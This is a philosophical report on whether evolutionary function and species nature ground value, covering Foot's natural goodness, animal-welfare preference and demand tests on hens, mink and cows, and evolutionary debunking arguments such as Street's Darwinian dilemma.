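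The cultural argument has a gap, because even if a custom spread because it helped the Nuer to conquer, its function is not automatically a standard for the Nuer themselves. Foot's critics could close the gap by replying that she judges people by the features that play a part in their way of life, and raiding plainly played a part in theirs. The second option also deserves more attention than Odenbaugh gives it. He rejects Cummins's theory of functions because it provides no standard, but the organisational and goal-contribution theories claim to provide one without relying on selection. Still, neither would obviously condemn a trait that helps a man or a tribe to flourish at others' expense.

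### Elephant seals and human reason

Foot's defenders take the second option and deny that it leads outside nature. William Fitzpatrick argued that the ultimate function of an animal's features is to replicate its genes. Male elephant seals fight for exclusive access to females and sometimes die from it, so he concluded that functions don't always serve the animal's welfare. Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, answers that an evolutionary account doesn't undermine or replace judgements about forms of life. Foot uses a different idea of function, in which fighting has a function because of its place in the life of elephant seals. Biologists can ask why the seals evolved to fight only once they know that fighting is part of how the seals live.

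Odenbaugh replies that biologists could rely on such judgements even if they aren't true, just as people may find it useful to speak of a chess computer's wishes. The reply is too sceptical about the plain descriptions, since elephant seals really do fight. It has more force against the step from "elephant seals fight" to "a seal that won't fight is defective", because biologists can study the seals without taking that step.

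Lott has a further answer for human beings. His *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012) argues that we learn what is good in human action from practical wisdom, not natural science. People, unlike lions, live by acting on reasons, so we cannot describe how human beings live well without saying which reasons are good ones. Evolutionary psychologists may find that men are inclined to dominate others, but their findings can't establish whether that inclination gives anyone a good reason to do so.

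Thompson takes a similar line in two other works. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), he argues against treating our knowledge of the human form of life as purely empirical. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, he imagines other intelligent species for which reasoning is only a way of getting what they want, or in which justice has no place. He thinks human beings are different, and that we know this "from inside", because taking justice seriously is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are. He accepts that our confidence in this must at some level be groundless.

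This protects morality from unwelcome discoveries, but Moosavi argues that it leaves unclear why the view still counts as naturalistic. If wise people must already know what is good in order to describe human nature, the description cannot explain why those things are good. Moosavi thinks the best defence is to show that norms for human beings are continuous with norms for plants and other animals, which are clearly part of nature. Foot's followers would then have to show that an oak has a flourishing of its own, and Moosavi thinks recent biological work on organisms is relevant to whether it does.

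Even if that defence succeeds, it does little to show what people owe to animals. The appeal to reason changes what counts as a good human trait but not the norms for lions. A lion that kills cubs would still be a good lion, but nobody would have any reason to help him kill them.

### Nussbaum's species norm

Martha Nussbaum uses species differently. Her capabilities approach judges a society by what its members are able to do and be, and in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she extended it to animals. She argues that an animal has a claim to the chance to flourish as the kind of creature it is, and that we should compare its life with the norm for its species. A chimpanzee that never learns a language is missing nothing that matters to chimpanzees, but a child who cannot speak is missing something important, and others should help the child communicate by other means.

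Nussbaum does not think that a capacity deserves protection just because it is natural. She leaves the natural human capacity for cruelty off her list of capabilities. Predators are more difficult, because a tiger that cannot hunt may be frustrated, while the gazelle it hunts suffers and dies. Nussbaum describes how the Bronx Zoo gave a tiger a large ball on a rope that resisted its attacks somewhat as prey would, so the tiger could use its strength and skill without killing anything. A male lion's capacity to kill cubs presumably would not deserve protection on her view either, though a substitute for it is hard to imagine.

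Nussbaum avoids the first half of Odenbaugh's dilemma because she evaluates natural capacities before endorsing any of them. That evaluation can't come from the species itself, and she openly relies on ethical judgement for it. She still uses the description of the species to identify which capacities to consider. Without it, we might not think to ask whether a tiger needs something to attack, or we might give company to a solitary animal.

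## What animals' choices show about their welfare

Researchers can find out whether a solitary animal would like company by offering it some and watching its response. Welfare scientists have tested farm animals this way since the 1970s. They have also developed ways to distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

### Choosing between two places

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference between them. When hens had to choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run, they clearly preferred the run, but their choice depended strongly on their previous experience. A hen may choose a cage because she is used to it, and she may prefer one cage to another but still be badly off in both.

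An animal's apparent preference can also depend on how it is measured. Dawkins describes an experiment in which Charlton and colleagues led dairy cows after milking to a point 48 metres from both a pasture and a barn with high-energy food. The cows chose the pasture about 66% of the time but spent more time indoors overall, and their behaviour depended heavily on the weather, the season and the time of day. A cow may want both grass and high-energy food, in which case the question of whether cows prefer to be outside has no single answer.

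Some experimenters measure how fast an animal approaches a place where something has happened to it. Jeffrey Rushen had sheep run down a corridor. At the far end, people held some of the sheep, held others while immobilising them with an electric current, and let the rest go. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became slower and slower, and eventually they were reluctant to go to the far end at all.

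Movement towards something does not always reveal a preference, in the sense of an inner state that ranks options. Bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of some chemicals, and plants grow towards light. So Dawkins puts more trust in tests where the animal has to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever down. If the experimenter then changes the rule and the animal learns to push the lever up instead, it is doing whatever brings the reward, which a fixed reaction cannot explain.

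### Raising the price

An animal may work for something without wanting it very much, so experimenters measure how much the animal wants it by making it harder to get. Animals have squeezed through narrow gaps, walked through water, crossed electrified grids and pushed weighted doors to reach rewards. Experimenters usually compare these efforts with how hard the animal will work for food. Cows, for example, will push as heavy a gate to reach a rotating brush that they can rub against as to reach food after an hour and a half without it.

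Suppose that a mink visits two compartments and that each has a door whose weight the experimenter can change. These figures are invented:

| Weight of door | Visits a day to the pool | Visits a day to the toys |
|---|---|---|
| 250 g | 40 | 40 |
| 500 g | 30 | 10 |

Economists describe how strongly purchases respond to price by their elasticity. Between two prices, it is

elasticity = −(change in log visits) ÷ (change in log weight).

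The elasticity of demand is ln(40/30)/ln 2, or about 0.42, for the pool and ln(40/10)/ln 2 = 2 for the toys. Demand is inelastic when this figure is below 1, which means the animal increases its total effort as the weight rises. This mink pushes 10 kg a day for the pool at the lower weight and 15 kg at the higher one, while its effort for the toys falls from 10 kg to 5 kg. People similarly keep buying bread when it becomes expensive but put off buying a car.

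Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, proposed that how hard an animal will work for something indicates how it feels about it. She also proposed that withholding something is very likely to cause suffering if the animal's demand for it is inelastic, meaning that the animal seeks nearly as much of it even when getting it takes more work. Her reasoning was partly evolutionary. Suffering evolved to help animals avoid threats to their fitness, so an animal is likely to suffer when it cannot do something it is highly motivated to do.

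Elasticity, however, does not account for how hard the animal must work to keep up its consumption, as Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) point out in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*. A mink that makes ten visits whether the door weighs 10 g or 20 g has an elasticity of zero, but it may give up at 100 g. Another mink may cut its visits from ten to eight when the weight rises from 1 kg to 2 kg. Its elasticity is higher, at about 0.32, but it plainly wants its reward more. Researchers therefore also record the reservation price, which is the greatest weight the animal will push, and the consumer surplus, which is calculated from the area under the demand curve.

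### Hens that work for a nest or a dustbath

A hen wants a nest mainly in the hour or so before she lays, so the timing of a test matters. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained twelve hens to push a locked door that opened after a set amount of work. In some tests, the door led to a nest box, and the hen began 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she was due to lay. In others, she had been shut in the nest pen for one to four hours, and the door led back to her home pen, which had food, water, litter and a perch. At 40 minutes before laying, hens worked about as hard to reach the nest as they did to get back to the home pen after four hours without food. They worked hardest for the nest at 20 minutes before laying.

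Weeks and Nicol (2006), in *Literature review of laying hen preferences*, describe an earlier test by Cooper and Appleby with similar results. Before laying, hens would squeeze through gaps only 95 mm wide to reach a nest box, although a hen is about 120 mm wide. They would do the same for food only after an average of eight hours without it. Hens that have never used an enclosed nest also look for one.

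The evidence about litter, which hens use for dustbathing, is less consistent. Hens without litter often go through the motions of dustbathing on bare wire, which may mean that they are frustrated. In one test, doing this did not reduce how much hens dustbathed once they got litter, so the imitation does not seem to satisfy them. But most studies that measured how hard hens will work to dustbathe have found that it isn't a high priority.

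In *Working for a dustbath*, Widowski and Duncan (2000) compared how heavy a door hens would push open to reach peat moss when they lived in a cage without litter and when they lived in a pen with a dustbath. If being unable to dustbathe makes a hen suffer, she should push much harder when deprived. Of the ten hens that opened the door, six pushed more weight when deprived, three pushed more when they had a dustbath, and one pushed the same. The averages were 860 g when deprived and 682.5 g when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few hens.

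Widowski and Duncan concluded that hens probably enjoy dustbathing when the chance comes up and that they do not suffer without it. If so, an animal that works hard for a reward does not always suffer without that reward, contrary to what Dawkins suggested in 1990. People will pay a lot for a concert and be content in a week without one. The distinction matters to a farmer who can afford only one improvement, since relieving suffering is usually more urgent than adding a pleasure. But Widowski and Duncan compared only two conditions in a small group of hens, and the hens did dustbathe significantly more often after deprivation.

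### Mink that push doors to swim

Mink farms keep their animals in wire cages about 90 cm long, with a nest box, water and food. Wild mink patrol territories along waterways and hunt on land and in the water. Opponents of fur farming say the cages frustrate mink, while the industry replies that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, so they must have adapted. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested whether the cages frustrate mink, using eight males and eight females from farm stock.

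Each mink lived in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool about 1.5 metres long with 20 cm of water. Five others held a second nest site made of hay, a raised platform, objects that changed daily, toys to chew, and a plastic tunnel. The last was empty, in case the mink just wanted more space. The experimenters made the one-way doors heavier each week, from zero to more than a kilogram. The pool came first on all four measures: total effort, reservation price, consumer surplus and inelasticity. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than the hay nest, which came second.

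Mason and colleagues then shut fourteen of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34% when they could not reach the pool and by 50% when they could not reach food. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The team reported no significant difference between the two increases, but with so few animals and such variable results, that is weak evidence that losing the pool and losing food were equally stressful. The rise in cortisol is still good evidence that losing the pool was stressful.

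Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *To swim or not to swim*, reviewed this and later work and were more cautious about what it implies for farms, although Cooper was one of the reviewers. Their main reasons were these:

- Mink differ. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with a water bath never went in.
- Mink valued a running wheel about as much as a bath when they had to press a lever for either.
- A later study by Warburton and Mason found that mink shut out of the bath scrabbled to get in, but it found no significant rise in cortisol.
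- Shutting a door that an animal is used to opening may be stressful whatever is behind it.
- Mink that have never had a bath do not consistently show more of the repetitive movements that indicate poor welfare.

The last point limits the original result most. The mink in the 2001 experiment knew about the pool, and Vinke and colleagues suggest that experience of swimming may create the desire for it. In that case, the cortisol results show that taking a pool away from a mink is bad for it, but not that a mink born in a bare cage misses one. That mink may still be worse off than it could be, just as we would think it good for a child who has never heard music to hear some, even though the child does not miss it.

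### Ancestral behaviour as a hypothesis

The ancestors of domestic chickens were junglefowl, which roost in trees at night and so avoid predators. Dawkins uses this example to explain how natural selection can help welfare scientists. An animal's genes influence what it finds rewarding. If roosting often saved hens' lives, those that found it rewarding left more descendants, so modern hens may well find it rewarding too. But that is only a plausible hypothesis, because humans have bred chickens for thousands of generations and the birds no longer live in a forest. Some behaviour that was vital to wild ancestors will have little value to their domestic descendants.

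A direct test supported the roosting hypothesis. Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, first measured the greatest door resistance that each of seven hungry hens would push through to reach food. Then, as the lights went down, they put each hen in a pen where a door led either to a real perch or to a sham one covered with a board to prevent perching. They raised the resistance in four steps up to the hen's maximum. Six hens pushed through for the real perch and only one for the sham. The median hen pushed 75% of her maximum for the real perch and 0% for the sham.

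These hens had grown up with perches, so the test doesn't show how much hens raised without perches want one. Weeks and Nicol add that hens place little value on perches in the daytime, as we should expect if the preference evolved for protection at night.

A hen in a locked barn still wants to get off the ground, even though she has no need to escape from foxes. Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls helps to explain why. The gulls carry empty eggshells away from their nests soon after a chick hatches, which protects the chicks from predators, but they do it whether or not a predator is near. Predation explains why the behaviour evolved, but other stimuli trigger it. For a hen, the trigger seems to be fading light, which also occurs in barns.

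Evolutionary history helps predict which behaviours an animal values, but a reasonably good test can outweigh it. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that domestic animals still value 60% of the behaviours that were vital to their ancestors and 20% of those that were not. Suppose also that a door test gives a positive result for 90% of the behaviours an animal values and 10% of those it doesn't. After a positive result, the chance that the animal values the behaviour is about 93% if it was vital to the ancestors and 69% if it was not. After a negative result, the chances are about 14% and 3%.

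Evolutionary history can also be an incomplete guide to what animals want. Ancestral mink had no running wheels and wild cows had no rotating brushes, so an adviser who considered only what wild animals do would probably have left out two of the things that mink and cows work hardest for.

### Is natural behaviour good in itself?

Much of the public thinks a good life for an animal is a natural one. In a study described in Bergmann (2020), *Naturalness and the Legitimacy of Thoroughbred Racing*, people rated a chimpanzee that lived a natural life with negative emotions as having better welfare than one that lived an unnatural life with positive emotions.

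The view once had scientific support. Konrad Lorenz thought that each instinctive behaviour had its own store of energy, which built up until the animal performed the behaviour. In 1965 W. H. Thorpe used this idea to argue that suppressing an animal's instincts could cause severe and prolonged emotional disturbance. Lorenz was right about some cases. Chickens deprived of dustbathing dustbathe more later, and cows prevented from lying down later spend more time lying down. But the model failed for much other behaviour. For example, an animal that never has to flee from a predator does not build up a need to flee. Most scientists gave the model up.

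The philosopher Bernard Rollin based his standard for treating animals on their *telos*, an Aristotelian term for the nature that makes a pig a pig. On this view, a pig that cannot root in the soil or live with other pigs lacks something pigs need, and we wrong it by keeping it that way. But Rollin did not think the telos itself was sacred. He argued in the 1990s that if engineers could produce hens with no urge to nest, so that they were content in cages, doing so need not wrong the hens, although he thought it would be better to change the cages. That suggests an animal's nature matters mainly because frustrating it makes the animal suffer.

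Yeates (2018), in *Naturalness and Animal Welfare*, separates naturalness from wellbeing. He measures how natural an animal's behaviour is by its similarity to that of the closest wild counterpart. He suggests using this measure to prompt people to look for suffering, to provide a rule of thumb about what is good for animals, and to help set a threshold for how far people may acceptably affect animals' lives. The last use does not depend on welfare, so someone might object to keeping tigers as pets even if the tigers were happy.

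Heather Browning, a philosopher and former zookeeper, holds that naturalness is irrelevant to understanding and measuring welfare. Browning's thesis on measurement, *If I Could Talk to the Animals* (2019), argues that an animal's welfare is its subjective experience over its lifetime. On this view, natural behaviour can improve an animal's life by being enjoyable or by preventing boredom and pain, but it has no other value for the animal. Browning also points out that the two sides often agree about what natural behaviour does to animals. They disagree about what welfare is, so another experiment on dustbathing would not settle the dispute.

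One can test Browning's view by comparing two hens that are equally healthy and contented all their lives. One scratches for insects in a wood, and the other solves food puzzles designed by a keeper. If the first hen's life is better *for her*, it is hard to say what makes it better without appealing to her ancestors or to our own liking for woods. People who still prefer the first life may be thinking of its beauty, or of what keepers ought to leave alone. Yeates's threshold allows for both thoughts without treating them as claims about the hen's welfare.

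### Health, wants and consciousness

Dawkins defines an animal's welfare as good, in the wording she has used since 2021, if the animal is healthy and "has what it wants". Both parts are necessary because animals want things that harm them. A dog bolts its food because its ancestors often failed to catch anything and had to compete over what they caught. When its bowl is full every day, the same habit can make it dangerously fat.

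The definition does not mention feelings, although in the 1980s Dawkins had helped to persuade scientists that animals' feelings were what welfare was about. Birch (2022), in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*, reconstructs her strongest reason for the change:

1. We should define animal welfare so that scientists can confidently check whether their measures of it work.
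2. Scientists can't yet reliably tell an animal's conscious emotions from unconscious ones.
3. If welfare consists of conscious emotions, scientists can't confidently check their measures.
4. So we should not define welfare in terms of conscious emotions.

The second premise rests on experiments with people. When an angry face appears too briefly for people to see consciously, they may still sweat. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain cannot see a face but can guess better than chance whether it is happy or angry. An animal's fear response might likewise occur without any feeling of fear. Birch notes that the human evidence is not conclusive, because a face that someone does not consciously see might still cause a feeling. He still thinks the possibility of a fear response without feeling is serious enough for the argument to work.

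Birch replies that Dawkins's definition leaves out what makes welfare matter. A paramecium is a single cell with no nervous system, but it can be healthy or unhealthy, and it backs away from strong salt solutions. Under the definition, it therefore seems to have welfare that people could harm. Yet ignoring a paramecium's wants is at worst a far smaller failing than ignoring those of a conscious animal. Welfare scientists also advise governments on questions such as whether to ban boiling lobsters alive, which depend on whether the animals can suffer.

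Birch advises against the compromise of splitting welfare into two concepts, "functional welfare" for what Dawkins measures and "experienced welfare" for what he cares about. Scientists who study human consciousness made a similar split in the 1990s, and he thinks it encouraged them to study the easier half and assume they were learning about the harder one too. He would rather keep one concept that includes both health and feelings, and accept that it will be hard to measure until methods improve.

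Birch seems right about why welfare matters, but Dawkins's methods do not depend on her definition. Someone who thinks hens are conscious can treat the weight a hen pushes as evidence about how she feels. The evidence is imperfect, partly because an animal can want something more without liking it more, as Berridge found in rats. Demand tests measure wanting, so researchers need other evidence, such as facial movements or stress hormones, to find out whether the animal enjoys what it gets.

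### Does a preference's origin affect its weight?

The roosting hen, the rat infected with *Toxoplasma* and the rationed broiler breeder may all want something strongly, but for different reasons. The hen's preference evolved because it kept junglefowl safe. If the manipulation hypothesis is right, the rat's attraction to the smell of cats evolved because it helps the parasite. The broiler breeder is hungry because companies bred her to have fast-growing chicks. The table compares what each animal would gain or lose by getting what it wants, according to three kinds of theory.

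| Theory of welfare | Hen gets a perch | Infected rat gets near the cat | Broiler breeder eats all she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Good if she rests more comfortably or feels less uneasy | Good for any pleasure in the smell, bad for the pain if the cat catches it | Good while it relieves her hunger, bad when she becomes ill |
| Desire-based | Good, and more so the more she wants it | Good in one respect, but it may defeat stronger desires, such as escaping | Good in one respect, but illness defeats other desires |
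| Function-based | Good if the preference is for getting off the ground, doubtful if it is for avoiding predators that aren't there | Bad, because the attraction serves the parasite and defeats the rat's own defences | Fulfils what breeders selected, but stops her from breeding |

On a hedonist theory, a preference's origin can matter only as evidence of whether satisfying the preference brings pleasure. Wanting and liking probably go together in many ordinary cases, because an animal that enjoys what it seeks learns to seek it again. But a parasite gains from making a rat approach cats even if the rat gets no pleasure from it, and a breeding company gains from a hen that eats more even if she does not enjoy her meals more. So if we know only that an animal badly wants something, learning that another party benefits from its wanting should make us less confident that the animal will enjoy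 it. We then have reason to look for signs of pleasure, and if we find them, the preference's origin is no longer a reason for doubt.

Desire-based theories raise the harder question because they treat satisfying a desire as good in itself. Philosophers who hold such theories about people often discount desires that come from brainwashing or manipulation. A similar rule might discount the rat's attraction to cats because the parasite caused it.

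Two variations on the case make this doubtful. If a small stroke, rather than a parasite, had made the rat approach cats, the attraction would be just as dangerous, and the fact that no parasite benefited would make no difference to the rat's welfare. If a harmless parasite made rats fond of running in wheels, and infected rats ran happily for hours and lived as long as others, it would be odd to refuse them a wheel on the ground that the fondness was not really theirs. In both variations, what matters is how the desire affects the rat's life.

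A defender of the rule could compare the parasite's effect to brainwashing, which people object to even when it makes the victim happy. But brainwashing bypasses a person's ability to reflect on what they want and to reject it, and as far as anyone knows, rats do not reflect on their desires in this way. The rat also didn't choose its fear of cats, which came from natural selection, any more than it chose the attraction.

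On function-based theories, a preference's origin affects its weight, which gives a quick and plausible verdict about the infected rat. If only functions that served the rat's own ancestors count, its attraction carries no weight. But the same verdict applies to the preferences in the cases of the harmless parasite and the wheel, where it is harder to accept. The hen's welfare also seems to depend on how badly she wants to get off the floor at night, while the theory makes it depend on which of several ancestral benefits we take to be the preference's function. Barnard and Hurst could reach the sensible conclusion about her by treating her unrest as a sign that the barn disrupts her design, but the unrest would be enough to support that conclusion without any appeal to design.

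The broiler breeder hen is the best case for the view that origins matter, because a company bred her appetite into her for profit and then refused to satisfy it. This probably makes the company's conduct worse, since the company caused the hunger and could have avoided it. Many people will feel that it also makes her hunger worse, but a wild bird that was equally hungry for equally long would feel just as bad, even though nobody was to blame. The origin of the hunger affects who is responsible for it and what they should do about it, but not how much it harms the hen.

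### Combining preferences with the life of the species

Several researchers now try to consider both what an individual animal wants and what is typical of its species. A simple way is to select options based on the species' typical behavior and let individual animals choose among them. Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*, used this approach to study access to grass, which European policy encourages partly because it lets chickens behave as chickens typically do. Nine hens had to push a door to reach food in one test and the outdoors in another. The door began at 150 g and became 100 g heavier every two days. No hen reached the food at 650 g, but some reached the outdoors at 750 g. The average hen's maximum was about 445 g for both, but as the door got heavier, visits to the outdoors declined less than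 visits to the food.

The result supports giving hens access to the outdoors, though it doesn't show that they value grass as much as food. During the food test, the hens received 90 g of feed each evening, enough to live and lay on, so they were working only for extra food. The outdoor test also came second, after the hens had had two more weeks of practice with the door.

Another approach counts wants and species-typical functioning separately. Dawkins's definition of welfare, that an animal is "healthy and has what it wants", already does this, although she criticises the appeal to nature. What counts as healthy depends on the species. A mouse's normal heart rate would kill a horse, and a male antechinus that lived for five years would be extraordinary. So the "healthy" part of her definition relies on a description of the species, much as Foot's account does, but it covers only the body's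 condition and not the whole way of life.

A stricter combination would count only preferences for things characteristic of the species. This would exclude the infected rat's attraction to cats, but also the mink's preference for a running wheel and the cow's for a brush, unless we described these as preferences for running and grooming. With descriptions that broad, almost any preference would count, including the rat's, since exploring interesting smells is characteristic of rats.

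If wants and health both count towards welfare, someone has to decide how much weight each gets when they conflict. Suppose we score the broiler breeder from 0 to 10 on each. Unlimited food gives her 10 for having what she wants and 2 for health, while a strict ration gives her 2 and 8. If wants have weight w and health has weight 1 − w, her welfare is 2 + 8w with unlimited food and 8 − 6w on the ration. The ration is better for her if w is below 3/7 and worse if w is above it. Experiments can make the scores more accurate, but they can't determine w. A hen bred to have a smaller appetite could score well on both, and then the farmer would not need to know w.

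## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a preference

Experiments on a hen cannot determine how much weight her wants deserve. People have to judge that by their own sense of what matters, which natural selection also influenced. Many of the arguments so far were meant to show that an evolutionary origin gives a preference extra weight, but other philosophers have argued that learning why we evolved to value something should make us less sure that it is worth valuing.

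### Darwin's hive bees

Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience. If people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would, like worker bees, think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, while hunger and anger are temporary, so an intelligent bee that spared her brother on a passing impulse would later regret it.

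Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would end human virtue. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue rested on such weak support, and he did not think the bees cast doubt on human morality. But the bees would feel as sure of their duty as we do of ours, and selection would help to explain both feelings, so it is hard to say why we should be the ones who are right.

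### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this worry into an argument against value realism, the view that some claims about value are true independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street counts desires and unreflective feelings of attraction among these attitudes, as well as considered judgements. A realist can say that killing one's brothers would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after endless reflection. The argument runs:

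1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has no relation, our value judgements could be right only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it has a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
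5. So realism cannot account for the influence of selection, and we should reject it.

To support the first premise, Street points out that most people think they have reason to stay alive, help their families and return favours. Hardly anyone believes the opposite, and creatures that did would have run off cliffs and attacked their own young. Street claims that our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than the judgements themselves. These tendencies later influenced what people said and thought. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that some situations called for killing other men's infants.

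The third premise concerns luck. Street compares a realist who accepts this premise to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Suppose we hold twenty basic value judgements, and in each case either the judgement or its opposite is true. If selection pushed us towards one or the other for reasons unconnected with the truth, the chance that all twenty are right is about one in a million, and the chance that at least fifteen are right is about 2%.

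A realist might reply that people can correct distorted value judgements by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection only tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted all of them, we would be testing distorted judgements against other distorted judgements.

The fourth premise rests on a comparison of two explanations. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street prefers a simpler account, in which the judgement "she helped me, so I should help her" works like the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface, because both connect a situation with a response that was useful to our ancestors. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. In her view, adding that their judgement was true explains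 nothing further.

Beliefs about fire are different, because explaining why it was useful to believe there was a fire requires mentioning fires. Street's account also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment. A realist who rejects that judgement can't say people came to hold it because it was true.

Realists can also suggest that our grasp of value is a by-product of general intelligence, like our ability to do astrophysics. But astrophysics extends a basic ability to learn about physical things, and selection favoured that ability because it was accurate. Street thinks a realist would need a similar story about some basic ability to detect value, which raises the original problem again.

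### One fact behind both

Realists have mostly tried to show that evolved values could match the truth even though nothing in evolution detected it. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes the problem to be a correlation between our beliefs about value and independent truths. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains, a realist of Enoch's kind can't say that the beliefs constitute the truths or that either causes the other. But a third fact could be responsible for both. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* quotes the fact Enoch chose, that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good". The explanation then goes like this:

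1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
2. So things that promote it tend to be somewhat good.
3. Selection favoured ancestors who valued things that promoted it.
4. So what those ancestors valued tended to be somewhat good.

This reduces the twenty coincidences in the example to one. If survival is good, many of our judgements come out right together.

Erik Wielenberg has a similar explanation for rights, which Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* describes from a critic's point of view. Mental abilities such as reason evolved because they raised fitness. They enable anyone who has them to believe that they have rights, and if any rights exist, having these abilities guarantees that one has rights.

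Both explanations start by assuming something about value, which is what the debunker doubts. Enoch could answer that we also rely on our senses to check whether our senses are reliable. We do, but our senses can fail those checks, which have revealed blind spots and illusions. Enoch's premise is a much weaker test, since a hive bee that could reason could use it to argue that killing her brothers is somewhat good because it helps the colony to reproduce.

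Enoch's premise that reproductive success is "somewhat good" is also a bridge premise from biology to value, like those that have caused problems throughout this report. The male antechinus reproduces successfully but dies as a result. The word "somewhat" allows for such cases, but it also means that Enoch's explanation gives little help in deciding whether satisfying a particular evolved preference is good on balance.

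Other realists deny they need any such link. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's version of realism, which holds that each subject has its own standards of truth, escapes Street's dilemma as she states it but faces another version of it.

### Where the doubt stops

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes the pattern that debunking arguments share. A belief has a cause that does not tend to produce true beliefs, so the belief is unjustified. For example, if you learn that you chose an opinion by flipping a coin, you should give it up. The opinion might still be true, and the argument does not support the opposite opinion.

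Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary origin discredits some moral judgments but not others. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a horror of close-range violence, which is ancient, but not of killing from a distance, which is recent. Peter Singer concludes that the difference between the two ways of killing has no moral importance. He thinks utilitarianism, which tells us to do whatever produces the most well-being, survives the criticism because selection would not have favoured impartial concern for everyone.

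Kahane objects that concern for other people also evolved. He imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own garden, until a friend tells him that his grass is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if an evolutionary origin discredits our concern for relatives and friends, extending that concern to everyone won't justify it. Utilitarians also need to say what well-being is, and the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by selection. Kahane therefore thinks that debunking arguments, if they work at all, would overturn far more than their users expect.

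He also points out that a debunker doesn't need to show that a tendency is an adaptation. A tendency that spread by chance or as a by-product would be no more likely to lead to the truth than an adaptation. Arguments from biological function depend on difficult evidence about what selection favoured, but the debunking argument mostly doesn't need it.

The doubt also applies to views about animals. One of Street's examples of a judgement that selection explains is that killing a human is far more serious than killing another animal. This may not help animal advocates, because sympathy for animals probably has evolved roots too, and undermining the belief that animals matter less does not show that they matter equally.

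Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, considers whether some moral beliefs escape the influence of selection and could be used to check the rest. His candidates include kindness to small animals, concern for distant peoples and impartial benevolence, none of which seems likely to have helped people leave more descendants. He concedes that selection might still have produced these beliefs indirectly. But the examples make it doubtful that selection explains everything we value, and Kahane adds that values differ too much between cultures for selection to explain them all. He suggests that if only some beliefs have a strong evolutionary explanation, we should lower our confidence in each according to how much selection influenced it.

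A further reply is that causes of this kind may not be the whole explanation even where they are present. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. An explanation of a competent mathematician's beliefs would be incomplete if it didn't mention that the mathematician had understood a proof. If people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, a purely causal account of their morality would be incomplete in the same way. The comparison doesn't prove that people do recognise such reasons, but it means the debunker can't simply assume that they don't.

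Other critics say Street's argument proves too much. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out the objection that if the argument undermines reasons for action that are independent of our attitudes, it also undermines such reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do. Street thinks her argument extends to reasons for belief, so she must either defend that result or find a relevant difference between the two kinds of reasons.

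### Is the badness of pain an illusion?

The debunking argument seems least credible when applied to pain. Selection explains why burns and broken bones hurt, since animals that enjoyed injuries would have left few descendants. But this explanation gives a person with a broken leg little reason to doubt that the pain is bad.

Street's argument about pain concerns the claim that a person's pain gives them a reason to stop it. She asks realists whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain.

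Suppose pain is only a sensation, so that someone could be in pain and not mind. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a drug that goes further and makes a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. The patient still has good reason to let the leg heal, because walking is useful, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives the patient a reason to get rid of it.

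If they say yes, then pain is bad at least partly because the creature in pain minds it. Minding is an evaluative attitude, so the badness of pain depends on our attitudes, but realism requires it to be independent of them.

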